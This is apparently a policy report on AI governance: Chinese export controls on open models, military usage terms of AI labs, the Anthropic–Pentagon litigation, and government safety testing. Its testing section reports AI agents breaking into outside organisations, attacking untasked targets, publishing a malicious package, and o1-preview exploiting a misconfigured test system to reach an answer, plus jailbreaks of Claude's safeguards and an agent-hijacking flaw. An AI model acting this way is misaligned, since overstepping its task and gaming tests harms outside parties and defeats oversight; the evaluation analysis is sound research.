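China may now restrict its own open models. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option was to stop public release. On 16 October, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI.

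Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that Beijing's proposal would require an export licence for any frontier model that has at least two trillion parameters, uses at least 10^26 operations in training, or ranks in the top ten on a recognised leaderboard. Beijing proposed the same computing threshold as the Diffusion Rule a month before Washington abolished that rule. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower proposal, in which the parameter threshold applies only to models trained on data that China considers important to its security or economy.

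The draft excludes technology already in the public domain and would allow easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. It could add little more than paperwork. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, which no earlier revision of the list had required. A month later, the scope of both the controls and the registration duty was still unsettled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

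"A Closing Door on Open Weights?", a CNAS commentary published in October, described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. If China stops releasing open models, American companies will keep the ones they have downloaded but will not get the next ones. They would then feel the dependence that the House committees fear, though less suddenly than Anthropic's customers did in June. That would also be a good time for an American company to offer a replacement.

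### What would settle the dispute

Before a developer publishes an American model's weights, the government could test whether they would help arm China. CAISI and the Defense Department could choose a set of military tasks, such as sorting intercepted messages or planning a jamming operation, and fine-tune both the new model and the best Chinese open model for them. The American model would fail the test if it did clearly better, because publishing it would give the PLA a new capability. Llama 3.1 405B might have failed in July 2024, when it was the strongest open model in the world. An American model no better than Kimi K3 would probably pass today, and blocking its release would lose American developers customers while denying China almost nothing.

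The test would miss any models China keeps secret. Officials could partly make up for this by tracking which models Chinese military researchers name in their papers and purchasing notices. If those researchers went back to American weights after a new release, that would suggest the release had helped them.

If Beijing holds back China's largest models, their users' response may be the best evidence of how the market behaves. A widespread move to American open models would show that companies choose the best open model they can get, whoever made it, and that an American ban on publishing would therefore hurt the United States. If most users switched to closed services or kept their old Chinese models, American openness would matter less than its supporters claim. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers would need figures on the models that companies run privately, and the proposed bill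 of materials could supply some of those figures.

Cursor's experience could show sooner how hard it is to switch. The company told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August 2026, develops the Grok models and can offer them as an alternative. If Cursor can rebuild Composer on an American model within a few months and keep its customers, the comparison with Huawei is wrong. If its costs rise sharply or programmers leave for a rival that still uses Kimi, the committees' fear of dependence will look much better founded.

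## Who sets the terms when agencies use the models?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's rules banned customers from using its models for "military and warfare". By December, OpenAI was helping a weapons maker defend American forces against drones, and Anthropic's Claude was available on a classified network. The companies set their own limits on military use and relaxed them as they took on government customers.

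### How the laboratories became defence suppliers

OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use on 10 January 2024. It still barred customers from using its models to develop weapons, injure people, destroy property or spy on communications. The company said that some national security work fitted its mission, and that it was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with tools to secure open-source software. Under the new policy, an officer could ask ChatGPT to summarise a report about missiles but not to help design a missile.

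On 26 June Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy, written into its contracts with selected government agencies. The agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as uncovering human trafficking or covert influence campaigns, or giving early warning of military action. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons.

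OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos National Laboratory, announced on 10 July, was for research. The lab's scientists would test whether GPT-4o, which can process images and speech, helped people with biology tasks such as growing cells and inserting genes. They wanted to measure the danger as well as the benefit. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not relax OpenAI's ban on weapons work.

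Meta's terms for Llama had forbidden military use and espionage. On 4 November, three days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built a tool on Llama, Meta made an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta's examples of permitted uses ranged from helping mechanics search aircraft maintenance documents to planning operations. Meta also said it would offer Llama to government agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The ban still applied to the Chinese army. Meta's announcement listed no military uses that its new partners had to avoid, so this was probably the broadest permission of the year.

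On 7 November Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that Claude would run inside Palantir's data-analysis software, on Amazon servers approved for information classified up to Secret. Analysts could use it to find patterns in large amounts of data and review documents quickly, while officials would still make the decisions. Anthropic's June restrictions still applied, but the Pentagon was now using Claude through a contractor, so Anthropic was less directly connected to its users.

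On 4 December, OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership to improve systems that detect, assess and respond to incoming drones. OpenAI said the work was limited to defending American personnel and facilities and did not break its rule against building systems to harm people. Some of its employees doubted that the limit would last. Their doubt was reasonable, because software that identifies hostile drones could also help identify targets with people in them.

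None of these six steps withdrew a permission a company had already given. A company that can relax its limits by editing a policy can also face pressure to relax them further, and in 2024 the public had no way to hold it to the old limits.

### What Biden's framework allowed agencies to do

Agencies also had their own rules for using AI in military, intelligence and other national security systems, which the Biden White House set out in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), the companion to NSM-25. The framework banned some uses and allowed other "high-impact" ones if the agency took precautions. The lists of banned and high-impact uses often covered the same subjects.

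| Subject | Banned | Allowed with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects | Tracking people solely because they exercise their rights | Classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other threat |
| Biometrics | Inferring religion, ethnicity or politics from biometrics alone | Identifying or tracking a person in real time for military or police action |
| Immigration | Letting AI make the final decision on a person's status | Letting AI significantly influence that decision |
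| Intelligence reports | Circulating analysis by AI alone without warning the reader | Circulating it with a warning |
| Nuclear weapons | Removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use them | Using AI to design or test nuclear materials that could accidentally become weaponizable |

Agencies also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested the system and had trained staff oversee the estimates. Some of the other bans added little to existing law. For example, one barred agencies from using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech, which was already illegal.

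Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to write down the system's purpose, expected benefits and possible failures. It could not use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. The agency also had to test the system in realistic conditions, check for unlawful discrimination and, where practicable, get a review from someone who had not helped develop it. It had to train operators, guard against their trusting the system too much, and make particular people accountable for decisions. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following these rules.

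A chief AI officer had to assess the particular system before waiving a precaution, and report the waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. Agencies would publish the number of waivers they granted each year. Waivers applied only to the precautions, not to the bans. This was a strength, but civil-liberties groups objected that the agencies were still policing themselves.

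The framework left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. That directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The framework also did not settle what should happen when a supplier's rules were stricter than the government's.

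### Why a supplier might keep its own limits

Language models sometimes give confident wrong answers, and in a targeting system such an error could kill the wrong people. A developer knows how its model fails and may be the first to know how often. If it says the model is unsafe for a particular use, an agency does not make the model safer by insisting on a contract without that limit.

A supplier can also object that a use is legal only because legislators never imagined it. For example, American agencies can buy some location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine them with other data into a profile of almost anyone. A company that refuses to help breaks no law, since businesses are generally free to decline to sell a service, and Congress can still change the law.

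The government's best reply is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Commanders answer to elected officials, Congress and the courts, and they often know classified facts that a supplier does not. If the armed forces used five models with five sets of rules, the same lawful operation might be allowed under one set and forbidden under another. During an attack, an officer needs to know that the software will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, stresses this uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

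The government has a strong argument against a company that could interfere with an operation already under way, but a much weaker one against a company that states its limits in advance and lets the government buy elsewhere.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out most of the facts of the 2026 dispute. Anthropic had built "Claude Gov" models for national security customers. The Pentagon had been using them since March 2025 and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million that July. It had also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review.

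By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon went well beyond the exceptions of June 2024, permitting offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts.

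Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would declare the company a supply-chain risk and stop its own contractors from working with Anthropic, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

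Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even outside defence. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, the agreement showed that one company's limits can do little to restrain a customer with other suppliers.

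Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying them, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Biden's framework, still formally in force, would not have settled the dispute. It left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's directive. It banned tracking people "solely" for exercising their rights, but an agency could still have searched millions of Americans' records to find a few spies. The agency would have needed to take precautions if it used AI to label someone a threat.

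### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Judge Lin suspended Hegseth's and Trump's orders on 26 March 2026 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in her case allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier because an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. But the evidence showed that after delivering Claude, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asked it. To change Claude, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon could test first.

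The government then relied more on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, and conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government's only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and that this argument relied heavily on the company's public criticism. She ruled that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech without first giving it a chance to respond. She also ruled that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

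On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, might sabotage or manipulate a system. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and decided that the designation did not depend on Anthropic having hostile intentions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malice.

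The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also relied on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer government researchers. Lin had given little weight to what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

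The courts disagreed about motive as well as law. The D.C. Circuit found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not from its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Lin's account fits the evidence better. Hegseth announced the designation before his staff had written the justification, he attacked the company's "rhetoric" in the announcement, and his department kept negotiating with Anthropic after labeling it a threat. If the Pentagon had only needed a supplier without restrictions, it could have let the contract end and hired OpenAI.

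The majority had a better argument about the technology, which was that nobody can fully predict what a language model will do and a refusal during combat could cost lives. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that description also fits the models of Anthropic's competitors, so it is a better reason to test every model before relying on it than to exclude one company.

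Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They included Jake Sullivan, who had defended Biden's voluntary approach in 2024. They argued that companies could not keep their safety commitments if the Pentagon might blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A developer watching the case could reasonably conclude that it is safer to train its models to refuse fewer requests, or to keep quiet about the limits it wants.

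In November 2026 Lin's permanent injunction still blocked the first designation, but the second was in force. According to Mondaq's summary, contractors must remove Claude when a Pentagon contracting officer directs them to in writing, not automatically. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

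### NSPM-11 and the supplier's off switch

On 5 June 2026, while litigation was still pending, Trump replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance with a new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the military depends on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

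The word "capability" means that a supplier's promise not to switch off a model is not enough if the supplier could still do so. That requirement is hard to meet with a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can always cut off the connection. The surest way to comply is to put a copy of the weights on machines that the government or a trusted contractor controls. This makes the government's access more reliable, but it also gives spies another copy to steal.

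On the evidence before Judge Lin, Claude Gov already met much of this standard, because Anthropic could not access it after delivery. How Trump's instruction applies to the Pentagon's two objections, the usage policy and the refusals trained into the model, is less clear. A usage policy does not itself block any use, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its own, but a trained refusal can block a use without any action by the company. If officials read the instruction to cover trained refusals, they could demand a model with far fewer of them.

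Trump's memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies can waive this rule for up to a year if national security requires it, whereas the waivers in Biden's framework let them skip safety precautions.

Trump's requirement is sensible for an off switch, because no army should depend on a weapon that its manufacturer can disable during a battle. But the supplier's main source of power is its control over the next model, which the requirement cannot remove. A company that has handed over this year's weights can refuse to supply next year's, and an old model loses much of its value when rivals have better ones. NSPM-11 tells agencies to buy from several suppliers, which protects against that better than any contract clause.

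### What open weights change

An agency that downloads an open-weight model does not need a working relationship with its developer. It can run the model on a classified network, train it not to refuse requests, and keep using it after the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind. Meta's exception of November 2024 therefore gave the Pentagon legal permission for uses that Meta had no technical means of preventing. NSPM-11 lets agencies adapt open-source models as well as commercial ones.

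The permission still mattered to contractors, because a company that breaks a licence risks a lawsuit. The government risks less, because under federal law a copyright owner can claim money from it for using a work without permission but cannot get a court order to stop it. Whether copyright covers weights at all is also unsettled.

Open weights favour the government in its dispute with suppliers. If Claude had been an open model, Anthropic could have published its objections to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the Pentagon would not have needed the company's agreement to use the model for them.

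The agency would also have to find and fix the model's faults itself or pay someone to do it. Many of the strongest open models in 2026 were Chinese, and the House committees wanted to ban those from federal systems. An agency that wanted the best model available would usually still have had to deal with a company like Anthropic or OpenAI.

When an agency uses an open model, the remaining limits on the agency come from the law and its own rules. Trump ordered a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems to replace Biden's, but the agencies that write such policies also want to use the models. Congress could bind these agencies more firmly by deciding how far they may use AI to analyse Americans' data and when a person must approve an attack. Those limits would apply to every model, regardless of its maker or licence.

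## What voluntary testing found, and whether it lasted

In the autumn of 2024, government scientists tested two frontier models before the public could use them. Anthropic released the first, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October, and OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December. Both companies had signed testing agreements with the US AISI in August. The UK AISI ran its own tests alongside the American ones, and the two institutes published their results together.

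### The tests of Claude and o1

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested Claude's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the same abilities in o1 but did not test its safeguards, and the version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one. To see what each new model added, they gave the same tasks to models already on sale, including GPT-4o and the June version of Claude.

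In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software described a task and the available tools, the model proposed a command, and the software ran it in an isolated environment and returned the result. This continued until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. In the American hacking test, each model had ten attempts at each of 40 public "capture the flag" challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt.

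| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best model compared with Claude | o1 | Best model compared with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 40 public challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" tasks (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "apprentice" tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving an AI model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
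| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking scores, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. Scores for improving an AI model are scaled so that zero is the starting model's performance and 100 is the best human result.

On the American hacking challenges, o1 solved everything that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. But neither o1 nor Claude solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

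UK AISI's hacking scores were less stable. On "apprentice" tasks, meant for someone with one to three years of professional experience, Claude succeeded at five of 14 (36 per cent) in the first test and six of 13 (46 per cent) in the second. UK AISI gives two different scores for o1 on these tasks, 46 per cent in its summary and 36 per cent in its detailed results.

In biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research, such as how to correct a faulty laboratory procedure. Both models did worse than human experts on most of the five groups of questions. When given software tools, Claude slightly outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. None of the tests covered biological weapons, so the results are of little use in judging the danger that most worried the White House. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

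Claude's safeguards did badly in both institutes' tests. UK AISI reused an attack it had developed against the June version, unchanged, on the new one. Claude complied with about 78 per cent of the harmful requests in a public test set at the first attempt, and with 98 per cent when the testers tried five times. US AISI also got past the safeguards in most cases, using methods that anyone could find online. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes' shorter account, calls this consistent with earlier research on other models.

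The safeguard results showed "significant shortcomings," as the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said. The group said the same of the biology results, but those were less alarming, because a jailbreak can only give users access to abilities a model already has, and experts still did better than Claude on most of the questions.

The institutes said their access was limited, but not how many days they had with either model. Time mattered because o1 had faults in how it called tools and formatted its answers. The testers adapted their software, but on one British set of tasks o1 still succeeded only 24 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for o1-preview, the early version OpenAI had released in September. A low score could therefore reflect a fault that OpenAI would soon fix. UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time available, and both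 institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a verdict on whether a model was safe to release.

In a third exercise that autumn, US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore AISI ran Llama 3.1 405B on three standard benchmarks, mainly to practise testing together. They admitted that the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish good models from one another.

### Did a finding change a release?

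There is no public evidence that either test changed or delayed a release. The institutes gave both companies their initial findings before launch. If those findings included the attacks on Claude's safeguards, Anthropic released the model knowing how easily people could bypass its safeguards. That was defensible in 2024 because competing models had the same weakness and Claude was not much more capable.

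The institutes published their findings on Claude on 19 November, four weeks after its release. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report released with the model, mentions the government tests but not their results, which became public later.

The companies may have made changes without announcing them. The clearest public example of such a change came in September 2025, when OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI, the successor to AISI, had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have taken control of the user's session by combining the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent. OpenAI said that the attack worked about half the time and that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI found them after the product was on sale, so the example supports giving government testers continuing access more than it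 supports testing before release.

OpenAI's changes to its plans for GPT-5.6 in 2026 may be another case of a company responding to a test result, but OpenAI has not said what it changed or whether a test result was the reason.

### The classified nuclear tests

In November 2024 Axios reported that the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration had been secretly testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April to find out whether it would reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. The agency planned to continue until February 2025 with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither the agency nor Anthropic has published the questions, the scores or an overall verdict.

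Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a list of the model's correct answers would be a guide to bomb design. But the agency could safely have disclosed how long it had the model and whether it asked Anthropic to change anything.

The partnership produced one known safeguard, a classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. The program separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as reactors and medicine. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to write artificial conversations for testing the program. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests. Outsiders cannot check that figure, but the method shows how weapons specialists can improve a commercial product without handing over secrets.

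### Weaknesses in the design

A short test can show that a model is dangerous, but it is poor evidence that a model is safe, because testers have a few weeks at most and millions of users then have months to find methods the testers missed. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged this and planned longer tests after release, which would come too late for an open model.

The institutes were right to give developers the results first, because a company needs time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. But they should have set a date for publication. If they had promised to publish a summary on the day a model was released, customers could have used it when deciding whether to buy, and a company that ignored a serious warning would have had to explain why.

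The institutes also had no power to delay a release. This probably made no difference in 2024, because neither model did anything in the tests that would have justified stopping its release. The hardest case for a voluntary system, in which testers find a grave danger and the company wants to launch anyway, therefore never arose.

### What survived the change of president

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, day 88 of the timetable in NSM-25. This removed the basis for the compulsory reports to Commerce, but it did not close AISI or cancel its agreements with the laboratories. NSM-25, a separate document, stayed in force until June 2026, but the agencies have published little about which of its testing deadlines they met.

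AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still be the companies' main contact for voluntary tests. Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, examine foreign models for hidden faults, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

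Much of the institute's work continued after it was renamed CAISI. It still tested models for hacking and biology capabilities, kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and signed new ones with other companies. The government wanted to know what new models could do, and the companies wanted advice and goodwill, whoever was president. But Lutnick had been able to redirect the institute without asking Congress.

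### The executive order of June 2026

By 2026 the administration wanted its own testing system. The law firm Lewis Brisbois attributes the change to the emergence of more capable frontier models. Trump withdrew a first version of an executive order on AI over fears that it would make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He signed a later version on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, includes the view that the two versions were practically the same.

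In White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, Trump begins by criticising the constraints his predecessor had placed on developers. He then sets up a process with these main steps:

1. Security agencies measure a model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks. Linklaters, a law firm, names the NSA as the agency responsible, while McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* adds the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.
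2. A model that passes the agencies' threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. "Trusted partners" can also get early access, so that they can find and repair flaws in their software before attackers use the model to exploit them.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stress that Trump expressly denied creating any compulsory licence, preclearance or permit. That denial covered only this order, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models.

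| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, as an interim rule | Hacking ability above a threshold set by classified benchmarks |
| Main dangers | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Duty on the developer | Report training plans, security and test results | None |
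| Access before release | Not required, arranged separately by AISI | Voluntary, up to 30 days |
| Leading agencies | Commerce | NSA, Treasury and CISA |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Trump's threshold measures ability instead of computation, which avoids the main weakness of Biden's. But the benchmark is classified, so developers cannot study it in advance, which makes it harder to plan a release. The order also does much less than Biden's about biological weapons. It does not restore the duty to report, so it does not require a company that declines to take part to tell the government anything.

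Austin and Barsky (2026) observe that Trump's AI order gives the NSA and the Treasury central roles in oversight. Unlike a standards body such as NIST, the NSA breaks into foreign computers, so it can have reason to keep a software flaw secret. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that NIST, which houses CAISI, is among the agencies Trump told to work on the framework, so CAISI can still contribute, though it no longer leads.

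In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Skadden advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days when planning a release, and says the framework could become a basis for stronger oversight. In 2024 some investors feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing, and the same worry now arises under a president they had supported.

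### NSPM-11 and NSM-25

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing rapid adoption. That fairly describes the sections on buying and using AI, but Trump also promised the laboratories more specific help with security than Biden had.

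| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' main contact for testing | AISI | None named |
| Tests of new models before release | AISI to pursue tests of at least two | No instruction |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy Department | No specific instruction |
| Test methods | For dangers to the public from commercial models | For AI systems used in national security |
| Sharing results | Safety tests to AISI within 30 days | No equivalent duty |
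| Help with laboratory security | Intelligence on threats, with help "as necessary" | Partnerships with willing companies |
| Agencies' own use of AI | Banned uses, and precautions for high-impact ones | New policy due within 90 days |

The security partnerships are the most useful addition. The defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA had to develop them by 3 October 2026. Under the White House text, the agencies may share intelligence about threats, vet a company's staff, help protect its data centres and join its specialists in trying to break into its systems. They may also pay for security research that companies cannot do alone, and help companies stop rivals from distilling their models. RAND had argued in 2024 that companies would probably need this kind of help against the most capable states. The partnerships are voluntary, so a laboratory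 with weak security can decline.

The main loss is in public safety testing. Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the commerce secretary, and the public text does not mention CAISI. He asked the defence secretary, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence for standard methods of testing national security systems. Those methods should help an army decide whether its software is reliable, but a reliable model can still help terrorists. The order of 2 June partly fills the gap for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, the government has only CAISI's agreements and whatever the classified annex to NSPM-11 contains.

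### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. Each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

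The accord covers all five leading laboratories of 2024, whereas only two signed with AISI that August. But an auditor chosen and paid by the company is a weaker check than a government scientist, and an auditor without a security clearance cannot compare a model's answers with classified information. The accord would be a useful supplement to government testing but a poor replacement for it.

Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Creating the force moved AI oversight further from the standards agency where Biden had placed it.

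### Whether the tests looked for the wrong dangers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

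The joint tests of 2024 would not have predicted this behaviour, because they measured whether a model could complete a hacking task when told to. In 2026 the models attacked targets that nobody had given them. A model may be able to do this without being inclined to, and a test that rewards it for finding the hidden text is a poor measure of how far it will go to get that text.

There had been warnings. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that when a hacking challenge failed to start, o1-preview found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to get the answer. OpenAI considered this harmless, but also a small example of a model gathering extra resources to reach its goal. In UK AISI's hacking tests, Claude sometimes tried to reach blocked websites, which the institute listed among the technical limitations of its agent. Claude may only have been looking for a tool, but the same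 behaviour in a much more capable model would deserve investigation.

The 2024 tests were still worth doing. The break-ins of 2026 required the hacking skills that the institutes had started to measure, and a model without those skills could not have reached Hugging Face in pursuit of a high score. The institutes also needed to test what a model does without being asked.

The Next Web reports that UK AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulated network with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of the runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. The figure for GPT-5.6 was 6.3 per cent. Voluntary testing can therefore find this danger. But the results became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so publication was as late as it had been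 for Claude in 2024.

The incidents also showed that testing itself can be risky. For one set of tasks in 2024, US AISI gave its agents extensive control of their test environment and internet access so that they could install software. This was reasonable for models that could not solve a challenge that took a good human team 80 minutes. Giving a 2026 model the same access might cause the kind of break-in the test was meant to prevent.

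### How to measure the value of testing

The public record contains many test scores but almost nothing about what companies did with them. For each test, CAISI could publish how many days it had the model, how many serious weaknesses it found, how many of those the developer already knew about, and how many the developer fixed before release. None of this would reveal how an attack works. If government testers regularly found serious problems that the company had missed, and the company fixed them, voluntary testing would clearly be worth its cost. If the testers mostly repeated the company's own findings, the government would do better to spend the money on longer tests after release.

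A developer could also plant a weakness in a copy of its model, such as a hidden phrase that switches off the safeguards or a tendency to attack systems outside its task, and give the copy to testers without telling them what to look for. How often skilled teams found the weakness within 30 days would show how far to trust a clean result on a real model. If they usually missed it, a month would be too short, and officials should stop treating a clean result as reassurance.

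Neither exercise can show what a company will do when a test threatens an important launch. The best evidence would be what a developer did after government testers advised it to delay. The government should record its advice before the launch and publish it afterwards, even if the details stay classified. If companies followed the advice even when doing so was expensive, the case for a compulsory system would be much weaker. Congress would probably create one if even a single company refused and serious harm followed.
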